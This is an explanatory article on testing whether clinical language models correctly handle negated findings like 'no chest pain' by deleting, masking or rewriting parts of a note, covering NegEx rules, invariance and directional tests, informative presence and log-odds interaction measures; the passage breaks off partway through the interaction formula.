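# Testing whether clinical language models distinguish "no chest pain" from "chest pain" by perturbing their input

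## Negation in clinical notes and what it means for a model to encode it

A clinical note lists both what a patient has and what they do not have. A doctor who writes "no chest pain" has considered chest pain and excluded it, so a language model that estimates a diagnosis from the note should give a different answer than it would for "chest pain". Researchers can test whether it does by changing a few words of the note (perturbing the input), running the model again and comparing the two outputs.

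Suppose a model estimates the risk of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden fall in the blood supply to the heart muscle that includes heart attacks, from this note:

> 58-year-old man, sweating and nauseated. No chest pain.

Sweating and nausea both fit acute coronary syndrome. Chest pain is its best-known symptom, so the absence of chest pain should lower the estimated probability of the syndrome, though not to zero, since some people have heart attacks without any pain. A model that registered "chest pain" but missed the "no" would raise the estimate instead.

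*NSIDDx* (2026), which presents a diagnosis system for clinics with few resources, lists several such errors as negation inversion. The system turned "DENIED: hemoptysis" (coughing up blood) into hemoptysis, and "No remarkable family history" into hereditary fructose intolerance. A different error occurred in a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. The system's language model had inferred six of the seven "absent" symptoms, although nobody had explicitly denied those six, and this pushed the score of the correct diagnosis just below zero. A note with "no chest pain" carries different information from a note that doesn't mention chest pain, and a test of negation has to distinguish them.

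### Why notes record absent findings

A finding is any symptom, sign, test result or condition that a note mentions. Doctors write down absent findings because they diagnose partly by exclusion. They list the diseases that could explain the complaint, then shorten the list by ruling out findings that would support particular diseases. In *Evaluation of Negation Phrases in Narrative Clinical Reports*, Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001) give this as the reason to expect many absent findings in notes. They add that radiologists often list things they did not see in their reports to reassure the physician.

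One study ran a negation detector over 42,160 reports of ten types, dictated in July 2000 and stored at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. Depending on the type of report, the detector marked between 39% and 83% of findings as absent. It marked "chest pain" as absent 85% of the time. Physicians who checked a sample of 400 sentences agreed with 97% of the "absent" labels. The study did not measure how many absent findings the detector missed, so the true shares may well be higher.

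On notes like these, a program that labelled every mention of chest pain as absent, without looking at the surrounding words, would be right about six times in seven. A high score on ordinary notes is therefore weak evidence that a model takes account of "no", which is one reason for testing models on edited notes.

A negation cue is the word or phrase that marks a finding as absent, and a few cues account for most negations. Nawaz, Thompson and Ananiadou (2013), in *Negated bio-events*, cite a count by Mutalik and colleagues in 40 medical documents, in which "no" made up 49% of the negations, "denies" or "denied" 21%, "not" 13% and "without" 10%. In the much larger Pittsburgh sample, "no" and "denies" were also the two most common cues, at 51% and 15%. The mix depends on who is writing. "Denies" records a patient's answer to a question, so it is missing from the Pittsburgh radiology reports,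 where "no evidence" makes up about a quarter of the negations.

An experimenter who edits only "no" covers roughly half of the negations in clinical notes, and some of the others have no separate word to edit. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) counts prefixes and suffixes such as "non-" and "-free" as negation (a clinical case would be "pain-free"), along with verbs with negative meanings, like "deny" and "lack". Clinical documents also contain abbreviations such as NAD, for "no abnormality detected", and phrases like "normal chest x-ray scan", which *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) gives as an example of absence that the reader has to infer.

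### Scope, polarity and assertion status

The scope of a cue is the stretch of text it applies to. *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001), another 2001 paper from the Pittsburgh group, gives an example: "The chest X-ray showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia." Here "no" applies to the infiltrates but not to the tachycardia, a fast heartbeat. A scope can also include several findings. If the man's note read "No chest pain, sweating or nausea", deleting "no" would reverse three findings, and a change in the model's output would not show which of them had caused it.

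Polarity is whether the text states a finding as present or absent. Scope usually determines polarity, but not always. In "This is not the source of the infection", from the same paper, "infection" is close to "not", but the patient still has an infection. Nawaz and colleagues report a comparison of two ways of annotating biology texts, in which only 51% of the events whose key word lay inside the scope of a cue were negated. These events are statements such as one protein activating a gene, so the percentage does not apply to symptoms, but for symptoms too, locating the cue and its scope is only part of working out polarity.

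Present and absent are also too few categories for real notes. *ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended negation detection to conditions that are historical, hypothetical or belong to someone other than the patient. This fuller label is called assertion status. *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) uses six assertion statuses from the 2010 i2b2 dataset, a standard collection of annotated clinical text. The counts below come from that paper, but the phrases are made up to fit the example.

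| Assertion status | How it might look for chest pain | Findings in the i2b2 data |
|---|---|---|
| Present | "Chest pain since this morning" | 8,622 |
| Absent | "No chest pain" | 2,594 |
| Possible | "Possible chest pain, patient confused" | 652 |
| Hypothetical | "Return if chest pain develops" | 445 |
| Conditional | "Chest pain when climbing stairs" | 148 |
| Someone else's | "Father had chest pain at 60" | 131 |

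This list has no label for historical findings ("chest pain last year, none since"), but ConText does. A model could handle "no chest pain" correctly and still raise a patient's risk because of his father's symptoms, and a test that only adds or removes "no" would not detect this error.

### How NegEx finds negated terms by rule

Programs used rules to detect negation long before current language models, and some still do. The best-known set of rules is NegEx, described in Chapman and colleagues' paper on discharge summaries. NegEx processes one sentence at a time. A preparatory step removes the punctuation and tags findings by matching them against a medical vocabulary. NegEx then marks a finding as absent if a phrase such as "no", "denies" or "without" comes before it, with at most five words in between. A few phrases, such as "unlikely", come after the finding instead. A separate list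 of exceptions holds phrases that look like negation but aren't, such as "gram negative", which describes a type of bacterium.

NegEx correctly marks both cyanosis (a bluish colour of the skin) and edema (swelling) as absent in "extremities showed no cyanosis, clubbing, or edema". Cyanosis comes directly after "no", and edema comes three words later. NegEx would also mark chest pain as absent in "No chest pain".

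The published rules would mark pain as absent in "no increase in pain", because only two words separate "no" from "pain" and the 2001 exception list has no entry for "no increase". A reader would take the phrase to mean that the patient has pain and that it has not got worse. Later lists include "no increase" as an exception, such as the one in *ShifaMind* (2026), a system that assigns diagnosis codes to notes and detects negation in the manner of NegEx. However, someone still has to think of each such phrase and add it to the list.

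In the original test, on 1,000 sentences with 1,235 findings, NegEx caught 77.8% of the findings that physicians judged absent, and 84.5% of the findings it marked as negated were absent. An older program, which negated everything from the cue to the end of the sentence, caught more of them (88.3%) but was right less often (68.4%). The five-word window is a compromise between missing negated findings and wrongly negating others. *NegBio* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a long list in which the window is too short. In "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", the effusion is too far from "clear" for the early version of NegEx to reach it. Accuracy also varied by cue, with "no" right 92% of the time and "not" only 58%.

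An experimenter who uses such rules to choose which cues to edit will carry these errors into the test. For example, the patient has pain in both "no increase in pain" and "increase in pain", so removing "no" should barely change a model's estimate of whether pain is present. The test would record that correct result as a failure.

### The two kinds of model

Two kinds of language model do this sort of work, and they produce their answers differently.

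An encoder, such as BERT or its medical variants ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, processes the whole note and turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects both the token and those around it. To build a risk model, developers add a small classification layer and fine-tune the combined model, meaning they train it on notes with known diagnoses. For the 58-year-old man, such a model returns one number, say a probability of 0.20 for acute coronary syndrome.

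A generative model, such as those of the GPT or Llama families, predicts the next token of a text and has no built-in output for acute coronary syndrome. The experimenter puts the note into a prompt, adds a question such as whether the patient has the syndrome, and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word. The experimenter can score a list of candidate diagnoses in the same way. These probabilities depend on the wording of the question as well as on the note, so the wording has to stay fixed while the note changes.

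Kocaman and colleagues built models of both kinds for labelling assertion status, and report an accuracy of 0.962 for a fine-tuned Llama model against 0.901 for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024. They work for John Snow Labs, the company that makes the fine-tuned models. High accuracy on this task does not show that a diagnostic model uses negation properly, because a model may answer correctly when asked whether the patient denies chest pain but ignore the denial when it estimates the risk.

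Truong and colleagues gave generative models sentences to complete, such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of", and counted how often the completion named something that ibuprofen is. The outputs tended to be similar with and without the negation, and within the GPT-Neo family the larger models did worse. Those models are now several generations old, and even in 2023 the newest instruction-tuned one scored above chance on tests of reasoning with negation. The results are a reason to run the test on a current model, but they can't be used to predict its outcome.

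### The perturbation-based explanation

Write *x* for the original note, *x′* for the edited note and *f* for the model's output, whether that is the encoder's probability or the generative model's score for "yes". A perturbation-based explanation is the difference

*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*).

Suppose the model gives the man's note an estimate of 0.20, and deleting "No", so that the note ends in "Chest pain.", raises it to 0.45. The difference is −0.25, meaning the estimate is 25 percentage points lower with "No" than without it. Suppose also that deleting the whole sentence "No chest pain." from the original note gives an estimate of 0.30, a difference of −0.10. Both differences are valid, but the first compares denying chest pain with affirming it, and the second compares denying it with leaving it out. Each difference depends on both the original note and the edited text *x′*, so reporting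 it without specifying *x′* is incomplete. Instead of deleting words, an experimenter can also mask them or rewrite the sentence.

*Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026) uses the deletion of a whole clause. Its procedure splits a patient's account into clauses, one for each symptom, complication or part of the body, removes one clause at a time while keeping the rest grammatical, and records

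Δ*P*(*s*) = *P*(*y\** | *X*) − *P*(*y\** | *X* without *s*),

where *X* is the full account, *s* the clause and *y\** the diagnosis in question. A symptom that supports the diagnosis gives a positive value, because the probability falls when the symptom goes. For "No chest pain" and acute coronary syndrome the sign should be negative. The procedure also sets a requirement in the other direction: removing an incidental complaint should move the probability by far less than one percentage point.

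A model's output can change for reasons other than negation. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) evaluates medical and general models on rewrites that keep the clinical meaning, such as changing "Patient reports no chest pain or shortness of breath" to "No chest pain or shortness of breath is reported by the patient". If a model's estimate shifts as much between these two sentences as it does when chest pain changes from absent to present, the shift in the negation test is not evidence that the model encodes negation.

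### Four things "the model encodes negation" can mean

People who claim that a model encodes negation may have any of four claims in mind.

1. *Readability*: one can tell from the model's internal vectors whether the note states chest pain as present or absent.
2. *Sensitivity*: the model's output changes when the polarity of chest pain changes.
3. *Correct use*: the output changes in the right direction, and the change concerns the right finding.
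4. *Mechanism*: an identified process inside the model causes the output to change.

The weakest sense in which a model can encode negation is that the negation can be read from its internal vectors. Researchers usually test this by training a probe, a small classifier that takes those vectors as input. But a system can carry information it doesn't use. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), a philosophical paper, gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age without any cognitive system being involved. It argues that a strong statistical dependence between a state and a variable does not make the state play a part in how the system handles that variable. This point is especially relevant to language models because the word "no" is in the input. It would be surprising if the vectors kept no trace of it a few steps later, but the classification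 layer might still ignore that trace.

Sensitivity describes a model's behaviour, and a model can also be sensitive to negation for a poor reason. It might learn to lower every risk estimate slightly for each "no" in a note, perhaps because long lists of denials tend to come from fairly healthy patients. Its estimate for the 58-year-old would correctly fall when "No" is added before "chest pain", but it would also fall for "No rash. Chest pain." This model would fail the test of correct use, which requires "no" to change only the contribution of the finding in its scope. Correct use also requires an outside standard for the right direction, because we know from medicine that chest pain should raise the risk of acute coronary syndrome and can't establish this from the two outputs alone.

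The claim about mechanism is the strongest, and philosophers have proposed criteria for it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three that Harding proposed in 2023 for saying that a pattern of activity in a model represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the property. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies similar criteria to parts of a neural network. In the clinical example, one would look for an internal state that differs between "chest pain" and "no chest pain", and then show that changing the state changes the risk estimate. One way to change it is activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of the model into another. The third criterion would become relevant if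 the state took its "present" value on a note that denies chest pain and the risk estimate rose accordingly, because the state would then explain the mistake. *Representation in large language models* leaves this criterion out, on the ground that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success at a task, so accuracy and error explain nothing by themselves.

The four claims are only loosely connected. A model that uses negation correctly must be sensitive to it, but negation may be readable in a model that is not sensitive to it or does not use it correctly. A mechanism for handling negation may also be real and still shift the model's estimate in the wrong direction.

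An experimenter can test sensitivity directly by changing the polarity of a finding in the note and checking whether the model's output changes. This method can also test whether the model uses polarity correctly, provided the experimenter edits other findings and cues for comparison and has a clinical reason to expect the output to change in a particular direction. Even then, the evidence is limited. *ShifaMind* measures how much the predicted probability of a diagnosis drops when related terms are removed from a note. It treats the drop as behavioural evidence that the model is sensitive to those concepts, but does not match each concept to a diagnosis.

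Editing a note gives one-sided evidence about whether the polarity of chest pain (whether the note affirms or denies it) can be read from a model's internal vectors. If the output changes and the model involves no randomness, the vectors must have carried some trace of the edit, but that trace could reflect the word "no" and not the polarity. If the output stays the same, the vectors may still fully encode the polarity. The model may not use it, or other findings in the note may already have pushed the estimate close to 0 or 1.

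Editing a model's input cannot establish how the model processes negation. One model might combine "no" with "chest pain" early, at the word "pain", and pass on a single "absent" signal. Another might carry "no" and "chest pain" separately through most of its layers and combine them only at the end. If both models give the same estimates for every version of the note, editing the note cannot distinguish them.

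## Choosing what to delete, mask or rewrite

For the 58-year-old man, deleting "No" raised the estimate from 0.20 to 0.45, while deleting the whole sentence raised it only to 0.30. Each edit makes the note describe either a different patient or the same patient with less known about him. So before running the model, an experimenter should write down what the edited note would mean to a clinician and which way the estimate should move.

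*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposes CheckList, a method for testing language models. It sorts edits by how the tester expects them to affect the output. In an invariance test, the output should stay the same. For example, changing the name of a city in a tweet should not change how the model classifies the tweet's mood. In a directional test, the output should move a certain way, or at least not the opposite way. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet aimed at an airline should not make the model rate the tweet as more positive. Both tests compare the outputs for the original and edited text, so the tester doesn't need a correct answer for the edited text.

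Comparing a model's predictions across versions of a note is useful in medicine because nobody knows the true diagnosis for an edited note. In *What Do You See in this Patient?*, van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021) changed the age, gender or ethnicity stated in a test set of 9,829 hospital admission notes and compared the models' predictions with one another, not with the recorded outcomes. They argue that even an unedited record has no real ground truth, because it shows only one of the many courses the patient's care could have taken. They also suggest applying the method to negated symptoms.

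### Seven edits to one note

Each of the seven edits in the table changes only the sentence "No chest pain." in the man's note. The last column follows the textbook reasoning that the absence of chest pain makes acute coronary syndrome less likely.

| Edit | New ending of the note | What it means | Expected estimate, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "No" | "Chest pain." | He has chest pain | Higher |
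| Mask "No" | "[blank] chest pain." | He may or may not have chest pain | Between the original and "Chest pain." |
| Delete "No chest pain." | (nothing) | Nobody has said anything about chest pain | Somewhat higher |
| Mask "chest pain" | "No [blank]." | Something unnamed is absent | Somewhat higher |
| Neutralise the finding | "Chest pain: not specified." | Chest pain is unknown | Somewhat higher |
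| Swap the cue | "Denies chest pain." or "Negative for chest pain." | The same as before | Unchanged |
| Swap the finding | "No knee pain." | Knee pain is absent, chest pain unmentioned | Somewhat higher |

Deleting "No" works well here partly because "Chest pain." happens to be something a doctor might write. Deleting "without" from "sweating without chest pain" leaves "sweating chest pain", so the experimenter has to change "without" to "with" instead. Long notes also repeat findings. If the man's note says "denies CP" further down, removing one "No" makes the note contradict itself, and a muddled output from the model would be unsurprising. The experimenter therefore needs to edit every mention, just as Guellil, Andres and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries*, told the doctors who labelled their 2,040 documents to mark every mention of an event, repeats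 included.

Masking "No" looks like a gentler version of deleting it, but it asks the model something else. The blank shows that a word is missing, and the model may guess which. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2022), in *Improving negation detection with negation-focused pre-training*, trained a model to do exactly that: they hid the cue in sentences like "No serious complications such as hypertension, diabetes" and had the model restore it from the other words. A diagnostic model without this training may still have learned how often doctors deny chest pain. In the Pittsburgh reports the detector marked 85% of mentions as absent. Suppose a model took 85% as the chance that the blank hides a "No", and averaged its two estimates accordingly:

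0.85 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.45 ≈ 0.24.

Masking "No" barely moves the estimate from 0.20, while deleting it moves the estimate by 25 points. Someone who expected masking to behave like deletion would wrongly conclude from the masking result that "No" has almost no influence on this model.

Deleting the whole sentence removes the finding from the note. If the omission is itself uninformative, the model's estimate for the shortened note should be an average of its estimates for "Chest pain." and "No chest pain.", weighted by how likely chest pain is in a sweating, nauseated man of 58. The result must therefore fall between 0.20 and 0.45, and the figure of 0.30 in the example corresponds to a 40% chance of chest pain. *MedClarify* (2026) removes whole categories of information, such as symptoms or laboratory tests, from published patient cases to imitate an incomplete work-up, and the diagnostic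 accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B falls. This measures how much the model's accuracy depends on the missing information. It can't show how the model treats a denial, because removing the symptoms removes both present and absent ones.

Masking "chest pain" leaves a note that still rules something out but no longer specifies what. The estimate should be close to that for the note that doesn't mention chest pain, but here too the model can guess. Sweating and nausea make "chest pain" a likely guess for the masked words, and if the model makes that guess, its estimate will hardly move from 0.20.

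"Chest pain: not specified." avoids the blank and keeps the topic in the note while removing the information about whether the man has chest pain. But a model that lowers its estimate whenever a negation word appears near "chest pain" would treat the sentence as a denial. Running the deletion as well gives a partial check, because both edits leave it unknown whether he has chest pain. If the two estimates differ a lot, the model is responding to the wording or to the mention of chest pain.

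Replacing "No" with "Denies" or "Negative for" is an invariance test, although the phrases aren't perfectly equivalent. "Denies" reports what the patient said, while "Negative for" can also introduce a test result, and a careful reader might trust them slightly differently. A shift of one or two points would matter little next to the 25-point shift from deleting "No", but a shift of ten would mean that the model handles some negation cues and not others.

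Replacing "No chest pain." with "No knee pain." removes the denial of chest pain and adds a denial that has nothing to do with the heart. The new estimate should therefore be compared with the silent note's 0.30. A model that gives 0.20 for both denials has probably learned to lower the risk for any denial.

### Absent, unmentioned and unknown

Several of these edits depend on distinctions that annotators of clinical text routinely make. *MOSAIC* (2025), a system for classifying radiology reports, has separate codes for abnormalities that a report mentions, negates ("No pneumothorax."), leaves uncertain ("The cardiac size cannot be evaluated.") or doesn't mention. *Automatic identification of heart failure diagnostic criteria using text analysis* describes a simpler scheme for whole visits, in which each sign of heart failure is asserted, denied or unknown.

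A note can also mention a finding without indicating whether the patient has it. Guellil and colleagues cite an unfilled template, "Type of Fall: / Site of the fracture: / Operation date:", in the notes of a patient who hasn't fallen. Their guideline classifies this as an "implicit mention", along with laxatives prescribed to prevent constipation. "Chest pain: not specified." resembles the unfilled template more than a denial.

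Whether a reader can treat an unmentioned symptom as absent depends on how complete the record is. If a cardiology clinic's form lists every symptom the patient reported and chest pain is not on it, a reader can conclude that he reported none. If a note about a sprained ankle doesn't mention chest pain, the reader can't tell whether he had any. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on this judgement with 2,500 pairs of synthetic questions. The two versions in each pair have the same question and observed facts, and differ only in coverage. In one version the source completely covers what the question asks about, so the correct answer is "no", and in the other it doesn't, so the correct answer is "unknown". Another set of questions uses real documents, including public drug labels, for which the model sees a full section of warnings, a single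 subsection or a summary.

Models from three families often answered "no" where "unknown" was correct, especially when the text only implied that the source was incomplete. Changing the prompt did not reliably fix this. It tended to reduce unjustified "no" answers but increase unnecessary "unknown" ones.

The questions in that study were not about diagnosis, but a diagnostic model with the same tendency would make the deletion test misleading. It would treat a note that doesn't mention chest pain as though the man had none, so deleting "No chest pain." would leave the estimate at 0.20. An experimenter might wrongly report that the model ignores the denial, when it actually uses the denial and treats the omission the same way. Deleting only "No" would distinguish the two explanations, because the estimate would stay at 0.20 for "Chest pain." only if the model ignored "No".

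### The same words in a different order

All the edits so far add, remove or replace words, so a model could respond to them by keeping count of words. It might have learned that "no" lowers risk and "pain" raises it, without connecting the two. A reordering test rules this out. Compare these endings for the man's note:

> Chest pain. No fever.

> Fever. No chest pain.

If the experimenter types everything in lower case, the two versions contain the same words and differ only in which finding the "no" applies to. A model that ignores word order must therefore give both versions the same score, whatever weight it has learned for each word. If a model applies the "no" to the right finding, it should give the version with chest pain a higher risk of acute coronary syndrome.

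CheckList includes a similar non-medical test. It gives a model "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" and requires it to recognise that the questions differ. In 2020 a version of RoBERTa, a BERT-type encoder, failed every case of this kind, although it had scored 91% on ordinary question pairs. This result is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that a model can be highly accurate on ordinary text and still fail to distinguish who did what to whom.

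A difference between the two endings could still have other causes. Fever changes polarity along with chest pain, and it also affects the diagnosis because it suggests an infection. A model that handled only the fever correctly could therefore pass. Replacing fever with a symptom irrelevant to the heart, such as an itchy scalp, makes the result easier to interpret.

Position is also a problem, because chest pain comes first in one ending and last in the other. A model that gave extra weight to whatever comes first would score the two differently without using "no". To check for this, the pair can be run again with the sentences reversed, "No fever. Chest pain." against "No chest pain. Fever." The man's actual symptom, chest pain, now comes last. A model that only gives extra weight to the first finding will rank the wrong version higher in one of the two pairs, while a model that attaches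 "no" to the right finding will rank the right version higher in both.

A model that had memorised "no chest" and "no fever" as fixed phrases would pass both pairs, because "no" comes directly before the finding it negates in every version. The test rules out models that ignore word order, but it doesn't show that a model can work out which findings a negation applies to in a longer sentence.

### Cues that resist a simple edit

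Clinical notes contain many negations that an experimenter can't reverse by deleting one word.

The most common problem is a negation cue that covers a whole list. To add only chest pain, an experimenter has to rewrite "No chest pain, cough or fever" as "Chest pain. No cough or fever." The cue can also come after the list. Truong and colleagues quote a veterinary note, "thorac ausc and abdo palp NAD", in which NAD (no abnormality detected) covers both listening to the chest and feeling the abdomen. An earlier negation detector applied it only to the abdomen. Another of their examples, "No V+ or no D+", for vomiting and diarrhoea, has two separate negations, so removing the first "No" would leave the second in force. Deleting "No" from "No probs detected other than the skin lesions" would leave the skin lesions unchanged but give the animal other, unnamed problems.

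"He no longer has chest pain" means that he had chest pain and it has stopped. Deleting only "no" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and deleting "no longer" makes the pain current. Replacing "no longer" with "no" removes the earlier episode, but chest pain that went away an hour ago is still a reason for concern about acute coronary syndrome. The model's estimate for acute coronary syndrome should therefore be higher for "no longer has chest pain" than for "no chest pain."

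Deleting a "not" usually should raise the model's estimate of risk, but in "cannot rule out a heart attack" it should lower the estimate. The original phrase keeps a heart attack possible, while "can rule out a heart attack" does not. Deleting the whole word "cannot" leaves "rule out a heart attack", which doctors often write when they intend to check for one. Truong and colleagues found that their model, unlike the earlier detector, recognised a similar phrase, "not sure if anal glands", as doubt rather than denial. A script that deletes every "not" and expects the estimated risk to rise would count correct behaviour as an error on all such phrases.

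In "afebrile", meaning without fever, the negation is part of the word. Deleting the "a" leaves "febrile", a real word with the opposite polarity, but deleting the suffix from "painless" leaves "pain", a noun where the sentence needs an adjective. Rewriting the term with a separate negation word is safer. Petcu and colleagues treat negation by prefix or suffix as equivalent to negation by a separate word, as with "impossible" and "not possible". On that view, the model should give the same estimate for "afebrile" and "no fever", so the rewrite is an invariance test. A clinician might object that "afebrile" is usually based on a thermometer reading, while "no fever" may be based only on what the patient said.

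Expanding abbreviations requires someone who knows the local usage. Guellil and colleagues expand NAD as "nothing abnormal discovered", which matches the veterinary notes, but in American hospitals it commonly stands for "no acute distress". The first expansion gives the result of an examination, while the second describes how the patient looks. A script that used the wrong one would change the note's content when the edit was meant to preserve it.

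The word "normal" rules out findings without naming them. Petcu and colleagues class pairs of opposites as a kind of negation that one can detect only by comparing two statements, since neither word is negative by itself. For the man with suspected heart trouble, "ECG normal" (a normal recording of the heart's electrical activity) implies that several specific changes were absent. Deleting "normal" leaves only "ECG", with no result, and changing it to "abnormal" doesn't tell the model what is wrong. To test a particular finding, the experimenter has to name it, for instance by writing "ECG: no ST elevation", a change typical of some heart attacks. That wording still assumes that "normal" covered ST elevation. "Heart sounds normal" excludes a murmur only if someone listened in the right places, so the problem of completeness that Min and colleagues describe applies even to a single word.

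For cases like these, it makes sense to have clinicians read the edited notes before they are used to test a model. *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text* (2021) reports such a check, in which ten people with medical training judged automatically edited samples, including ones with deleted words, added negations and changed word order. For 10% of the samples, the vote on whether the meaning had been preserved was tied. Notes with tied votes are best left out of the test, because no result on them could count for or against a model.

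### Why the expected direction can be disputed

The table was based on the assumption that a denial of chest pain should lower the estimate. Medical teaching supports this, and *MedConsultBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that conduct consultations, assesses whether they use negative findings to exclude diagnoses or make them less likely. A denial should almost certainly lower the estimate compared with a note that says "Chest pain.", but it may raise or lower it compared with a note that doesn't mention chest pain.

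Doctors ask about chest pain more carefully when they suspect something, so the phrase "no chest pain" also shows that someone thought the question worth asking and the answer worth recording. In an invented example, an emergency department has three groups of 1,000 notes. The first group doesn't mention chest pain and is mostly about cuts and sprains, and 2 of these patients have acute coronary syndrome. The second group says "no chest pain", and 15 patients have it. The third says "chest pain", and 120 have it. Among the 2,000 patients with a recorded answer, the risk is 6.75% overall and 1.5% for those who said no. But 1.5% is still more than seven times the 0.2% risk among patients whose notes don't mention chest pain. A model trained on these notes would therefore be right to raise its estimate when "No chest pain." is added to a note that doesn't mention chest pain.

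Statisticians call this informative presence. In *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020) say it occurs when the presence or absence of a patient's data carries information about their health. They distinguish it from ordinary missing data, where somebody meant to record a value and didn't. In their example, one patient has a single blood pressure reading, taken when the pressure was at its highest, and another has none because nobody saw a need to measure it.

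The best evidence comes from laboratory tests. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was itself associated with whether the patient survived for three years. The timing of the order predicted survival better than the test result did in 118 of the 174 tests where they could compare them. Sicker patients also have longer records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that patients whom anaesthetists rated as severely ill (class 4) had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those rated healthy (class 1).

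Asking about a symptom costs far less than ordering a test, so the effect could be weaker for denials in notes. *Specificity of the Framingham Heart Failure Signs and Symptoms* (Law, Dey and Stewart, 2017) offers more direct evidence. It compared the records of 1,684 people who developed heart failure with those of 13,525 controls. Both positive and negative mentions of several signs, including swollen ankles and fluid around the lungs, were among the best predictors. Denials therefore helped to predict the disease, but the abstract doesn't report whether they predicted a higher or lower risk.

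One of the methods that Sisk and colleagues review makes the disagreement precise. It adds an indicator for whether a value was recorded. Adapted to chest pain, the model is

log-odds of the syndrome = β₀ + β₁*X* + β₂*Z* + γ*R*,

where the log-odds is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), *Z* stands for the rest of the note, *R* is 1 if the note mentions chest pain and 0 if not, and *X* is 1 if it says the pain is present and 0 otherwise. Changing "No chest pain." to "Chest pain." adds β₁. Adding "No chest pain." to a silent note adds γ. For the man's estimates of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.45, β₁ is about 1.19 and γ about −0.54.

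The sign of β₁ is medically clear because β₁ compares two patients who both have an answer on record. The sign of γ is open because γ combines the reassurance in the answer with the worry that prompted the question. Which of these is larger depends on the rest of the note. This man's sweating and nausea already give a doctor reason to ask about chest pain, so the question adds little and a negative γ is plausible. If the note contained only "No chest pain.", γ could easily be positive. Where a template prints the same denials for every patient, the question conveys no suspicion.

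So a result that looks wrong may be right for some purposes. A hospital estimating how many patients with notes like this one have acute coronary syndrome should let the model use the recording habits of the people who wrote them, but someone asking what the absence of pain implies about this particular man should not. Sisk and colleagues make a similar distinction between prediction and explanation. They also warn that models that rely on recording habits may work less well where those habits differ, such as in a hospital that introduces a template.

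Such patterns can mislead. When Van Aken and colleagues edited notes to describe the patient as transgender, all three of their models predicted slightly lower mortality. They attributed this to the training data, which included only seven transgender patients, most of them relatively young. The pattern may have been accurate for those seven people, but it would be dangerous for an 80-year-old transgender patient.

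A test of negation should therefore base its main claim on deleting "No", where both ways of reasoning predict a rise, and treat deleting the whole sentence as a separate measurement with no fixed correct sign. With a generative model, the experimenter can also try to remove the ambiguity by adding to every version of the prompt that this clinic asks all its patients about chest pain and records only some of the answers. If "No chest pain." raised the estimate relative to a note that doesn't mention chest pain, but lowers it once this information is added, the model was probably drawing on the reason for asking and had not misread the "no".

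## Measuring whether "no" changes the effect of "chest pain"

If a model applies "no" to the finding, deleting "No" from "No chest pain." should raise its risk estimate. The deletion would also raise the estimate of a model that merely lowers the risk for every "no", so telling the two models apart requires one more edit and some arithmetic.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) compares 26 methods that explain a model by removing parts of its input. It finds that they differ in how they remove a part, which output they explain, and how they summarise the changes in that output. The choice of edit determines how "no" or "chest pain" is removed, but the output and the summary must still be chosen. Either choice can reverse a conclusion about negation, even if the model stays the same.

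### Probability, log-odds and margin

Probability is the obvious output to record because a clinician can read it directly, but it can't go below 0% or above 100%. If a model already gives a patient a 2% risk, even the strongest reassuring evidence can lower it by at most two percentage points.

Log-odds, unlike probabilities, have no upper or lower limit. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, 0.12 to about −2.0, and 0.62 to about 0.5. If two findings are independent among patients with the disease, and also among patients without it, each adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so the effect of chest pain has a definite size on this scale. Log-odds are also easy to obtain. An encoder's classification layer computes them first and then converts them into a probability with the sigmoid function, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). For a generative model that answers "yes" or "no", the log-odds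 are the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", if we ignore all other possible answers.

Many tests instead have the model choose from a list of diagnoses. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, label each candidate with a letter, record the log-probability of each letter as the model's next token, and compute a margin:

margin of *d* = score of *d* − highest score among the other diagnoses.

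If the model gives acute coronary syndrome a probability of 0.50 and the next most likely diagnosis, pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), 0.25, the margin is ln 0.50 − ln 0.25 ≈ 0.69. A negative margin means that another diagnosis has a higher probability. Liao and colleagues caution that the margin measures preference within one prompt and is not a calibrated probability. A model may also favour a particular letter or position in the list, so the experimenter should repeat the test with the candidates in different orders.

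### The two-by-two comparison

To find out whether "no" changes the effect of "chest pain", one needs four versions of the note: with neither, with "chest pain" alone, with "no" alone, and with both. Writing *f* for the log-odds, the interaction is

*I* = *f*(both) − *f*(chest pain) − *f*(no) + *f*(neither).

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) build their method in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* on this expression and note that it is zero when two words don't interact. The expression equals the effect of adding "chest pain" to a note that contains "no", *f*(both) − *f*(no), minus the effect of adding it to a note that doesn't, *f*(chest pain) − *f*(neither), so it is zero when the two effects are equal.

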